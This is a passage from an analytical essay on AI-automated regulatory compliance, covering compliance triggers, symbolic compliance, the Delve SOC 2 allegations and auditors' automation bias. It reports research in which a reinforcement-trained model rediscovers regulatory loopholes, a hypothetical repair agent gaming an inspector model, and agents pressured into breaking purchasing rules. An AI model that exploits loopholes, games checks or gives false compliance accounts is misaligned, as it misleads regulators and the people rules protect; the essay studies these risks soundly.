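Even with an honest official, the trigger may come after the harm. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk but think it is smaller than it looks. An AI system that can't yet automate compliance is probably not very advanced, and less advanced systems pose less risk, at least where the risk grows with general capability. Many risks don't fit that condition. Frazier observes, for example, that a companion chatbot that manipulates young users takes little computing power to build. And in the pathogen example, the tool needs more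 than the general ability of the models it examines, because it must judge a specialised danger with an error rate of 1%, at a fixed price, to an official's satisfaction. A model could easily become dangerous before anyone could build such a tool.

The European Union has already considered and dropped a similar mechanism. When the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, it tied their start to the availability of technical standards or guidance. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that this support was ready, and no later than set final dates. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both were concerned about not knowing when the rules would begin. Parliament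 adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, and its announcement of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the fixed dates are meant to provide predictability and legal certainty. The final amendment kept the fixed dates.

An automatability trigger would be harder to apply than this one, because it is easier to tell whether a standard has been published than whether a tool has a 1% error rate. The proposal also already contained the backstop that Frazier suggests, but lawmakers still found it too uncertain. A firm that has to hire staff and redesign products needs to know the year in which its duties start, so a trigger meant to spare firms unnecessary costs also adds some by leaving the start date open.

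Rozenshtein raised another alternative, setting a deadline and letting industry work out how to meet it. California has sometimes done this with car emissions, demanding cuts before the technology for them existed. Frazier accepted the criticism that a trigger tilts the law towards delay, but thinks compliance tools are close enough that the wait would be short. O'Keefe, who worries more about regulating too late, compares the trigger with legislatures' usual inaction. If there are enough votes for a rule with a fixed date, a trigger weakens it, but if the realistic alternative is a promise to look at the matter again after a disaster, a trigger is an improvement because it binds the government in advance.

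Another difficulty is that AI companies would trigger their own regulation by building the tools. O'Keefe replies that they couldn't lawfully agree among themselves to hold back, and that outsiders could build the tools on top of existing models, including open ones. The law would then create a captive market for whoever built them first. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments or donors could help with training data, subsidised computing power and advance commitments to buy. Subsidies would matter most at the start, since no firm has to buy the tools until the trigger is met.

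### The benefit of the doubt for approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier think that if officials can identify tools that work, the law might also favour firms that use them properly. They suggest that inspectors could visit such firms less often or examine them less closely. In an enforcement case, the court could presume that the firm complied while it was using the tool, unless the regulator proved otherwise. Or a statute could treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits against the firm.

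Each benefit weakens oversight in some way. Fewer inspections give the regulator less information about the firm, although they free inspectors' time for riskier firms. A presumption of compliance reduces the regulator's power to act, because the regulator must gather enough evidence to overcome the tool's finding. That may be a sensible exchange if the tool is accurate and the presumption can be rebutted. A conclusive presumption is much harder to defend, because people harmed by a product would lose their negligence claim even if they could prove that the tool had been wrong.

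O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to any firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or that knowingly manipulated it. But inspections are one of the main ways to discover manipulation, and a firm that successfully cheated the tool would be inspected less often.

Frazier and O'Keefe also discussed gaming on the podcast, in terms of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier replied that firms have no reason to distort anything, because automated compliance doesn't reward them for a good result and they carry on as before while AI handles the paperwork. His reply doesn't cover the presumption for approved tools, which does reward a good result. O'Keefe conceded more. He said that AI systems may exploit a badly chosen measure more aggressively than people do, but that regulators could use AI to find a rule's weak points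 while drafting it.

Employees may be able to manipulate a compliance tool without tampering with its software. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines AI agents that buy supplies for a company under a rule requiring environmentally certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. Compliance depended on the model, the wording of the rule and the surrounding pressure. Employees could push a compliant agent into breaking the rule or get a non-compliant one to follow it. Governance instructions in the agent's standing prompt made it less vulnerable to this pressure but not immune. A compliance tool may therefore behave differently after a regulator approves it, depending on what staff type into it.

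O'Keefe and Frazier's other proposed safeguard is competition. If only a few vendors have approval, they can charge high prices, and the benefits will go to richer firms. Regulators might therefore grant the presumption only when several approved tools are available. This should help with price, but firms that can choose their own tool have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one, and the models that Marino and colleagues tested on AI Act documentation differed widely in leniency. To keep competition from lowering the standard, regulators would have to test approved tools for leniency repeatedly or assign them to firms.

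### Rules too complex for people

Ohm's main worry about cheap compliance is that legislators would lose a reason to keep laws short. At the moment, a legislature that adds a reporting duty hears complaints from everyone who will have to fulfil it. If AI fulfils each new duty at almost no cost, the complaints will stop. Legislators could then add detailed, technocratic provisions until no person could follow them, while firms responded with equally complex automated filings. Ohm thinks this would create openings for arbitrage, fraud and unfair competition.

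The damage would extend beyond the regulated firms. A judge has to decide what a provision means, and a rejected job applicant has to recognise that a firm may have broken one. Neither can do that if the law was written as though only software would read it. Firms might file more information than ever, but fewer people would have the skill to judge it, and documents that nobody needs to understand can stop reflecting what firms actually do.

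Ohm responds that lawmakers should keep rules on a human scale and not treat low costs as an excuse for complexity, but nothing in the argument makes it likely that they will. O'Keefe and Frazier even suggest that people who want to speed up automated compliance should favour policies that are easier to automate. That is reasonable when two rules would protect the public equally well. But it could also lead drafters to prefer a benchmark score to a public consultation, because software can produce the score but can't replace the public's input. A legislature could resist this by requiring a plain-language version of each duty and giving that version legal force, which would bring back some of the friction that automation removes.

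### What compliance technology did at American brokers

Most of this argument rests on forecasts, but there is good evidence on an earlier generation of software. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues studied American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. In 2014, after a series of large frauds and the failure of the broker MF Global, the US securities regulator tightened its rules for "carrying" firms, which hold their customers' money and securities. Managers at these firms had to state that the firm had effective controls for keeping enough capital and for separating customers' assets from its own. Non-carrying firms, which pass customers' assets on to another broker, did not have to do this.

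The two groups offer similar services, and most customers probably don't know which kind they are dealing with. This allowed the researchers to use the non-carrying firms as a comparison group. In its simplest form, their estimate of the rule's effect is

$$\text{effect} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

where C is an outcome at carrying firms, such as the share that received a complaint, and N is the same outcome at non-carrying firms. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole industry, such as a rising stock market. The full model also adjusts for differences in size, staff and region. The complaints analysis covers 3,086 firms from 2010 to 2017.

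Carrying firms responded by increasing their IT budgets by 24% relative to the comparison group, and many bought an integrated record-keeping system for the first time. The chance that a firm received at least one customer complaint in a given year then fell by 4.4 percentage points, and the chance of customer-reported misconduct by 3.6 points. In an average year of the study, around 21% of carrying firms had a complaint and about 18% had customer-reported misconduct, so each fell by roughly a fifth.

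These complaints were mostly about unsuitable advice, misrepresentation and unauthorised trades, which the 2014 rule did not address. Charoenwong and colleagues explain the improvement as a by-product of the systems the rule made firms buy. Suppose a record-keeping system costs $100,000. A program that uses its data to spot suspicious messages from brokers costs another $5,000 and prevents $10,000 of damages. No firm would spend $105,000 to save $10,000, but once the rule has forced it to buy the first system, adding the second is profitable. Carrying firms did adopt more communication and customer-management software after the rule changed.

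The researchers tried to rule out closer attention from regulators or auditors as the cause of the decline. Complaints reported by regulators did not fall, and distance from the regulator's nearest office made no difference. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when brokers worked from home, firms with better technology were less likely to receive complaints. The researchers still can't exclude some effect of outside attention, which is hard to measure.

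In one of these tests, complaints that mentioned fraud, forgery, theft or similar conduct showed no decline. The researchers count this as evidence against the auditor explanation, since auditors would have looked hardest at such cases. It also means that the study found no improvement in some of the most serious kinds of misconduct, although these complaints are rare and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement. Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* notes that the team did not test whether customers' assets became safer, which was the purpose of the rule. In that article Zachary Kowaleski, one of the researchers, describes the expense as "not just waste". This seems right, but at smaller firms the increase in IT budgets was more than ten times the damages they avoided.

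The results for small firms go against the optimistic argument. The largest tenth of firms saw no significant change in IT budgets or profits. Among the rest, IT budgets rose by about 29%, and annual profits fell by an amount equal to roughly 21% of the capital they had held before the rule. In 2014, large firms that already had good technology became twice as likely to buy a competitor or an investment adviser. The number of carrying firms fell by about 7% in the counties where they employed the largest share of brokers, relative to other counties. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on anti-money-laundering software, similarly finds that institutions report large savings but that smaller ones may lack the resources to adopt the software.

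Language models could change this, because a small firm can rent one by the month without installing servers. They will help small firms a great deal if the cost lies in reading the rule and writing the report. But much of the brokers' spending went into replacing old record systems, and an AI agent needs reliable records as much as an auditor does. Those records also allowed brokers to supervise their staff better. A firm that used AI to produce an acceptable controls report from its old, scattered data would avoid most of the expense, but its customers would not get the benefit of better supervision.

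## Compliance on paper and compliance in fact

A broker that used AI to write a good controls report but left its records scattered would be practising symbolic compliance. The term covers policies, reports and certificates that look like compliance, and may be entirely true, but do not change conduct. Suppose the applicant-ranking firm sets up an ethics committee that meets every quarter and keeps careful minutes but has no power to delay a release. The firm can truthfully tell an authority about the committee, even if the committee has never changed a product.

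It is easy to confuse symbolic compliance with other conduct that defeats a rule or makes a file misleading.

| Conduct | Example at the applicant-ranking firm | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compliance | A committee reads every test report but can't delay a release | Ask which decisions the committee has changed |
| Fraud | A manager signs a report on a test that nobody ran | Prove the lie and punish it |
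| Honest error | An engineer tests January's model and files the result under May's | Have the firm repeat the test |
| Lawful avoidance | The firm redesigns the product so that it no longer counts as high-risk | Ask legislators to redraft the rule |

Symbolic compliance gives an overseer very little to act on. There is no false statement to prove, and if the rule requires only a committee or a policy, the firm hasn't broken it. The categories can also overlap. If a firm adopts a template policy in good faith, discovers a month later that it follows only half of it, and keeps sending the policy to customers, an honest error has become something close to fraud.

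### Older research on paper compliance

The idea is much older than language models. The sociologist Lauren Edelman set it out in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. Edelman surveyed 346 organisations and traced how they created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. These signalled compliance to outsiders but left managers largely free to carry on as before. The survey did not measure how much discrimination remained. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that American judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

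Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a harsher argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often reduces a company's liability if it has a compliance programme. Courts and prosecutors struggle to tell a programme that works from one that doesn't, so a company can get the legal benefit from a cheaper, cosmetic one. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes deterred misconduct. The presumption of compliance that O'Keefe and Frazier suggest for users of approved tools would offer a similar benefit, and the same objection would apply unless officials tested how the tools affected conduct.

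In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why another layer of checking may not help. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the activity itself, and organisations then reshape their work to suit the auditor. Power called these checks "rituals of verification", which reassure outsiders whether or not anyone has learned much. The AI Act's self-check for high-risk systems is prone to this, since the provider mostly compares its procedures with its own documents.

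Kenneth Bamberger extended the criticism to software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). Firms had bought systems that turned legal duties into automated controls and risk scores. Bamberger argued that, as a result, programmers were interpreting the law, the scores hid how uncertain the risks were, and regulators couldn't see how the systems worked. Bamberger thought these faults had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Someone at the firm still had to understand the system at least well enough to write an explanation for the regulator, but a language model can now write that explanation.

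### How much a convincing file tells an overseer

The worry about AI and symbolic compliance comes down to an argument about evidence.

1. Overseers can rarely watch a firm directly, so they judge it partly by its documents.
2. A convincing document is evidence of a well-run firm only if badly run firms produce such documents less often.
3. Until recently they did, partly because it was hard to write a convincing file without having done the work.
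4. AI makes a convincing file cheap for any firm.
5. So a convincing file now tells an overseer less than it used to.

The second premise is a standard result in the economics of signalling, which goes back to Michael Spence's work on education and hiring in the 1970s. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much is at stake. If *S* means that a firm is sound, *U* that it is unsound and *C* that its file is convincing, then

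$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid U)\,P(U)}$$

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 firms are sound, and that sound firms produce a convincing file 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. That makes 630 convincing files from sound firms and 90 from unsound ones. An overseer who reads a convincing file can raise the probability that the firm is sound from 70% to 630/720, or 87.5%. Now suppose that AI lifts the two rates to 98% and 88%. Sound firms then produce 686 convincing files and unsound ones 264, so the probability rises only to 686/950, or about 72%, and the overseer learns almost nothing from the file.

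The effect is worse for a regulator that uses files to decide whom to investigate. At the old rates, 280 firms had unconvincing files, and 210 of them were unsound. At the new rates, 50 firms have unconvincing files, and 36 of them are unsound. The regulator would miss 264 unsound firms instead of 90, and the drop in unconvincing files would look like an improvement in the industry.

All these rates are invented, and the conclusion depends on which firms AI helps most. If it helped only sound firms, such as small, well-run ones that can't afford lawyers, the rates might be 98% and 30%. A convincing file would then raise the probability to 88%, slightly more than before. But AI would probably help badly run firms too, since they can buy the same software.

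Legal annotators in Marino and colleagues' benchmark found model-written documentation of fictional AI systems fairly realistic, which is some evidence that models can write plausible compliance files for systems that don't exist. But the researchers had the model include any violation in the documentation, so they didn't test how well a model can hide one.

### Evidence from live systems

Supporters of automation answer the fourth premise well by pointing out that AI can also connect a document to the systems it describes. Software could take this morning's encryption status for every laptop from a firm's device management system and send it to the auditor, instead of the firm writing that all its laptops have encrypted disks. To pass, a badly run firm would have to falsify the data at its source or encrypt the laptops, and encrypting them may well be easier.

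If this kind of evidence cut unsound firms' success rate to 10%, and sound firms still succeeded 90% of the time, a convincing file would raise the probability that a firm is sound to 95%. Automation would then have made documents more informative than they were before AI. For the applicant-ranking firm, an authority could compare the model version in the test log with the version that ranked applicants that week. This would reveal that the engineer had filed January's result under May's model.

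How well this works depends on who controls the connection. A firm that chooses which systems to connect can leave out its contractors' laptops, and every record the auditor receives will still be accurate. The connection can also break by accident. Many duties also leave little trace in computer systems. A calendar can show that the board spent forty minutes on a risk report, but not that any director understood it.

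### The Delve allegations

In 2026 a dispute over Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, tested both sides of this argument. Delve sells software that prepares companies for security certifications, mainly SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is a licensed accounting firm's opinion on how well a company protects data. No law requires one, but corporate software buyers demand it and seldom look further once they have it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve promised to use AI to get companies through the process in days instead of months, and investors valued it at $300 million.

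In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft reports had been open to the public. It also accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and that their reports were valid. In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers calling itself DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long analysis of the leaked files.

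The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of them, in the part of the report that is supposed to describe the individual client. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and final verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business. Where someone had typed "sdf" into the spreadsheet as a company name, it appeared in the finished draft.

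Of the 494 reports, 259 were of the stricter type, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. According to all 259, the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. On paper, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff or lost a customer. All 259 reports were also missing the same word from the same sentence. One client had written its own detailed description, but its report still contained the standard tests and conclusions.

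According to DeepDelver, the platform offered clients ready-made board minutes, ten default risks and three imaginary security incidents, which they could accept with a click. The group also said that a public "trust page" listed a client's security measures before the client had done any work. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* highlights the group's claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical controls. DeepDelver also alleges that when some employees had not done their training or secured their laptops, Delve marked the checks as passed and supplied the evidence.

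A SOC 2 report needs an accountant's signature. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, which approved whatever Delve had drafted. Delve had presented its auditors as American, but DeepDelver concluded from company records and addresses that these two operated from India. One leaked draft had a third firm's name on the cover and Accorp's licence number beneath the conclusion.

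Delve denied the central claims on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it issues no reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions, and that clients can bring their own auditor. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit, and attributed the similar wording to standard frameworks that other platforms also use.

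Kaushik conceded more in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had dropped some audit firms, offered every active customer a free new audit, and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen the data and used it for a smear campaign. According to a TechCrunch story summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, had parted ways by early April.

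The evidence for identical text is the strongest, because anyone with the files can repeat the search, however the files came to light. Delve's explanation accounts for part of the overlap, since a standard framework would lead many clients to list the same controls, but it doesn't explain why none of 259 companies lost a customer. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, independently of the others, the probability that all 259 did so would be about two in a million. The evidence that auditors tested nothing is weaker, because a draft doesn't show what an auditor did after receiving it. DeepDelver found the same text in drafts and published versions, which is suggestive, but it compared them for only a few clients.

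If the allegations are true, much of this was fraud rather than symbolic compliance, and some clients share the blame. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones held liable.

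### What the accountants' professional body did

No court or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations, although at least one lawsuit over a data breach names Delve as a defendant. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has so far addressed the market as a whole. According to *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, by the security software company Lema AI, it announced that it would take action against members it found had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or not enrolled in peer review. In peer review, outside accountants check samples of a firm's work. Lema AI points out that a new audit firm can advertise for some time before its first review.

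In May 2026 the AICPA told its peer reviewers to look for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) names no firm, but the pattern it describes is much like the one in the leak. Work of this kind fails professional standards. Reviewers who suspect it should compare about five engagements from different partners, since a single file often won't reveal the problem. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria behind SOC 2 and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

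In February, a month before DeepDelver published, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that an auditor's independence is in doubt if the auditor accepts unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers the client promises a good result. DeepDelver reports hearing from Delve that no Delve client had ever failed an audit.

### AI, or the client who pays

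DeepDelver says AI had very little to do with it. The group found a set of templates, a spreadsheet that filled in names, and forms that asked for screenshots where the sales team had promised automatic connections. A chatbot gave generic advice, and more than half the time it said the evidence on the platform was insufficient, which made it stricter than the auditors on that point. Delve disputes this account and cites more than 120 automated integrations.

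One AI feature did save the author's company work by answering about 70% of the questions in a buyer's security questionnaire. Kaushik cites that figure as proof that the product's AI works. But the tool copied false claims from the company's template policies into its answers to the buyer, including that the company had device management software and had undergone a 200-hour security test.

The incentives explain more. The client wanted a certificate to close a sale, Delve competed on speed, and an auditor who depends on a platform for referrals has good reason not to delay its customers' certification. The software buyers, who relied on the report, neither chose the auditor nor paid for the audit. In one negotiation, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, it was quoted under $2,000 for both certifications.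 At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than twenty hours of work across the two audits. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) urges accountants to examine any contract they have with a company whose customers they audit, but companies paid their own auditors long before anyone automated the work.

AI matters more for future cases than for this one. DeepDelver exposed the pattern with a text search, and the AICPA's reviewers are also looking for identical documents. A language model could have worded each of the 494 reports differently, varied the sample sizes, and included a plausible incident in some of them. A reviewer might still find odd regularities in the results, but only by comparing many reports, and a buyer normally sees one.

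Some buyers caught the problem. According to DeepDelver, many large companies never opened the report and just ticked a box, but stricter ones asked for the security test itself and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company couldn't produce honest versions and lost several sales. The signalling argument implies that buyers should ask for evidence that a badly run firm finds harder to supply, and these buyers did. A model can also fake a security test report, so a careful buyer now has to ask the testers directly whether they did the work.

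### Models that find loopholes

In the Delve case, people decided which corners to cut. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would learn to defeat the purpose of a rule without being told to look for loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 of them on real regulations in which legislators or regulators had closed a loophole, and removed the fix.

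The researchers then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote plans. A second model simulated each plan's results. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the system added a rule against it, so the model had to find another way to raise its score.

In the 32 historical cases, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real fixes had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those fixes. When the researchers drew the same number of plans from the untrained model in one go, it found 54% of the loopholes, and 84% of its strategies matched a fix. So an off-the-shelf model may find many loopholes if someone asks it for enough plans.

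Some of this could be recall from training data, because news reports and policy documents had described the historical loopholes. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues added 20 invented rule systems and rewrote them as 20 more set in fictional worlds. In both groups, about a third of the strategies matched none of the loopholes the researchers had planted. Some of these may be real discoveries, and others might fail outside the simulation. Another model rated the historical strategies fairly feasible, with an average score of 2.8 out of 4.

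Existing safeguards did little to stop models from exploiting loopholes. Models refuse openly harmful requests, but they rarely refused when asked to score highly under a set of rules. New rules written by a model tended to close the obvious loopholes, and the trained model then moved on to subtler ones. In the simulation, a fix came after each round of training, whereas a legislature may need years to pass one.

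The experiment resembles Marino and Lane's proposed loop, in which a Mechanic repairs an AI system until an Inspector passes it. If a developer trained the Mechanic on the Inspector's verdicts, the Mechanic would be rewarded for passing inspection, and the easiest way to pass might not be to fix the product. Nobody at the firm would need to intend this, and the file would contain no lies. As O'Keefe suggested, regulators can use the same method to find gaps in a draft law and close them before it passes. This would help most with shallow loopholes, which are also the ones most firms would find first.

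### Ways around the AI Act

A firm can also arrange its affairs so that it has little or nothing to file. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) classify the ways companies might do this under the AI Act. They use "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, a strategy must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm.

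Their classification follows the order in which the Act applies to a company. A firm can first try to stay outside the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with some autonomy, so a firm might add a person who approves each output and argue that the product only gives advice. The risk may hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. The argument looks weak for hiring software, since the Act's high-risk list includes tools that help people evaluate applicants. Yew and colleagues compare this tactic to that of seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to breed similar plants that fell outside the definition.

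A firm within the Act's scope may look for an exemption. The Act exempts some open-source AI and systems developed solely for scientific research, and a company could stretch either exemption to cover a commercial project. Japan similarly used a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. If no exemption fits, the firm can aim for a category with lighter duties, as Chrysler did when it designed a 2001 small car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

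Most of this is still prediction. Yew and colleagues found few documented cases of firms sidestepping the AI Act at the time they wrote, and they relied mainly on examples from other laws. The motive is plausible, though. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while the largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm facing both has reason to obey the letter of the Act but interpret it in whatever way costs least.

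Cheaper compliance should weaken the motive to avoid the rules, which is a point in favour of automation. A firm that can prepare an Annex IV file for €5,000 has less to gain from pretending that its product isn't an AI system. But a firm that stays outside the rules also avoids the cost of meeting their substantive requirements, and AI makes it cheaper to look for a way to stay outside them. Avoidance also harms oversight more than a misleading file does, because an inspector can question a bad file but may never learn that a firm which filed nothing exists.

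## Whether people still check what the AI has done

Even a firm that files every required document needs someone to notice when the AI has made a mistake in one. At the applicant-ranking firm, that person is the manager who signs the agent's test report, and perhaps nobody else will ever read it. Catching mistakes therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read finished work from a machine that is usually right.

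### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, the manager signs a report that puts the error rate for disabled applicants at 8%, although the rate in the attached log is 80%. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem that the machine also missed. For example, the agent never tested disabled applicants, and the manager doesn't notice that the figure is missing.

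Psychologists studying aviation named the tendency in the 1990s, when computers already did much of the monitoring in cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events on a set of gauges, which were accurate and always in plain view. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but occasionally failed. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Simulator experiments with professional pilots found the same two kinds of error.

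A manager might also sign a wrong report for other reasons, such as overload, and these need other remedies. In the earlier example of a bank that monitors customer conversations, staff had to read about 156 flagged conversations to find nine real violations. Someone who starts skimming after the hundredth may not trust the software at all. In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practising auditors showed little scepticism towards red flags when the tool that raised them gave more false alarms. Teaching these auditors about the limits of AI would not help, but a tool with fewer false alarms might.

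Reliance can also be sensible. People rarely re-add a spreadsheet column by hand, because the errors they would catch don't justify the time. A reviewer whose tool errs once in 10,000 cases will sometimes approve a mistake and may still be right not to recheck everything. A single approved error is therefore not enough to diagnose automation bias. The diagnosis also requires knowing how often the tool is wrong on that kind of case and whether the reviewer could have noticed the error.

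Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. In experiments, auditors have shown both tendencies or something close to them.

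### Tests that auditors inherit

For *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2023; published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2025), Li, Brazel and colleagues gave 173 Dutch auditors the accounts of a fictional company. The company's sales had grown, in line with its budgets, related accounts and industry trends. But its employee and customer numbers had fallen sharply, a known warning sign of fraud because a shrinking company seldom sells more. The auditors had to estimate what sales should have been, compare the estimate with the accounts and decide whether to do more testing. They also learned that the work was about to go over budget and a deadline was close.

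Most participants saw the data in five charts. One group had helped develop the charts by planning what data to use and making one chart, which did not contain the warning sign. Another group learned that a colleague called Sam had made all five. A third group learned the same and also received a memo from Sam about the hours spent choosing and checking the data. The last group worked from the underlying figures instead of charts.

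| Group | Wanted more testing | Pursued the warning sign with the client or told their manager about it |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The auditors who inherited the charts did notice the warning sign. When the researchers asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, all the groups mentioned it about equally often, but they differed in what they did about it. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to psychological ownership, an auditor's feeling that the test is their own and that following up its results is their job. This failure differs from the one in the flight simulator, where people didn't look at the gauges. Training in how to spot anomalies would have done little for these auditors, because they had already spotted one.

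NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) presents the memo as an inexpensive remedy and calls 34% "substantially better" than 26%. With groups of this size, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The rise from 21% to 47% in the last column is better evidence for the memo because it is statistically significant. Even there, the memo seems to have worked mainly on auditors who scored high on a test of empathy. Among them the share rose from 11% to 55%, and among the rest only from 33% to 38%, though these subgroups were small.

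The group without charts did best on this measure, at 53%, so for these auditors inheriting a tool was worse than having none. But the group without charts spent nearly thirteen minutes on the data, compared with about nine for the auditors who had developed charts.

None of this involved AI, and the first group's part in developing the charts was small. Li and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to AI tools. This is plausible, because a person who reviews an agent's work inherits all of it. They found the effect only among auditors with more experience of data charts, so familiarity may not remove it. It is less clear whether the remedy would carry over. An agent can attach a memo to everything it produces, but if the memo worked because auditors sympathised with Sam's effort, they may not respond the same way to an account of a machine's effort.

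Automation might also worsen people's judgement on work that the AI had no part in. Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test this in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*. In the first, junior auditors either estimate a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors do the same and then move to another task, where the researchers will measure the quality of their judgement. Half of them will first rank reasons for finding work rewarding, to test whether this offsets any harm to their judgement. Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand over the first task will feel less in control and less competent, and will think less carefully about the second. No results seem to be out yet.

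### Auditors who discount AI

Other experiments have found that auditors give AI too little weight. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022), 98 audit managers reviewed an insurance company's reserve for future claims. Each manager read a memo suggesting that the reserve was $28 million too low. For half of them the memo came from a human specialist, and for the other half it came from the audit firm's own AI system. The memo explained its methods either briefly or in detail. The researchers then measured how large a correction each manager proposed.

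With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from a human specialist, as an earlier experiment by Commerford and other colleagues had also found. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the human specialist, and the difference disappeared. Managers had apparently favored the human specialist partly because they were willing to take an expert's word.

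Commerford and Holman recommend detailed explanations to overcome aversion. But every manager received the same evidence, so the experiment measured how much they relied on it, not whether they could tell good evidence from bad. A language model can explain a wrong estimate in as much detail as a right one. If the detail itself persuades people, detailed explanations could lead to automation bias.

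Some of the aversion may have little to do with the quality of AI. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), experienced auditors mostly ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. They then wrote about either their weakest or strongest skills before reviewing a client's estimate of an asset's value. The client had used an aggressive discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a value today. A specialist pointed this out to every auditor, but had relied heavily on AI in some versions of the case and less in others.

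Auditors who had just written about their weaknesses gave less weight to advice from a specialist who relied on AI and thought the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions never varied. Neither effect appeared among auditors who had written about their strengths. Peecher and colleagues interpret the discounting as self-protection by people who feel that their expertise is losing its value. They suggest that firms reassure experienced staff as well as retrain them.

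Discounting the specialist's advice made auditors more willing to accept the client's aggressive estimate. They may have felt they were being sceptical, but they were doubting the warning rather than the company they were supposed to be checking. A regulator should therefore take little comfort from hearing that auditors distrust AI.

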